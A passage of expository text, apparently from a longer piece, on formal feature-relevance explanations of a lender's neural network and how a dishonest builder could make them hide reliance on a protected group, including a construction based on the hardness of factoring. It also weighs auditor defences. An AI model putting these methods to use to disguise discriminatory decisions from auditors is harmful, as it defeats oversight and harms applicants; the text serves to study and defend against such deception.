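Requiring δ = 1 exposes the lender, because every sufficient reason then has to include the group. If a reason left the group out, someone could keep the region valid and change r to 0. Setting δ below 1 to allow a few exceptions was a sensible response to adversarial patches, but here the exceptions are all the real applications.

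Filling in realistic values also works. If the program only fills in valid regions, fixing the group guarantees the decision, while fixing savings does nothing. Valid inputs are easy to specify for an application form but not for photographs. Another possible defence is to train the network on incomplete inputs, so that the program no longer needs unrealistic inputs. But the builder controls the training, so an auditor who suspects the builder can't simply rely on it.

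These attacks show a different problem from the hardness theorem. The lender's network is easy to analyse, but the explanation misleads because of how the program fills in missing features. A better choice of filling would help, but more computing power wouldn't. The theorem concerns the time needed to find a small set under a given filling, and it applies to every fast method.

A dishonest builder could also exploit the theorem if nobody can quickly factor the product of two large random primes. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, which implies that every fast program fails in some case but not that the builder can find such a case. The builder picks two secret primes of 1,000 bits each and multiplies them to get N. The builder then follows the inapproximability proof, but replaces the formula with a circuit that takes two numbers greater than 1 and checks whether their product is N.

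The builder knows the primes and therefore which copies to fix, so with δ = 0.9 the builder knows a relevant set of at most 30,000 features. The builder can also add a million spare features. Any program that found a 0.9-relevant set with fewer than a million features could then be used to find the primes. We would fix that set, draw the other features at random until the circuit accepts, and read off the factors, which would take only a few attempts. No known algorithm for conventional computers can factor such numbers in a reasonable time.

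This construction shows what is possible in principle, but an auditor who inspected the network would notice a multiplication circuit and a million features with no apparent purpose. The auditor could also require the builder to supply a small set of relevant features for each decision, since checking a set by sampling is much easier than finding one. For the lender's network, the auditor would have to sample only valid applications, or savings would pass as the explanation.
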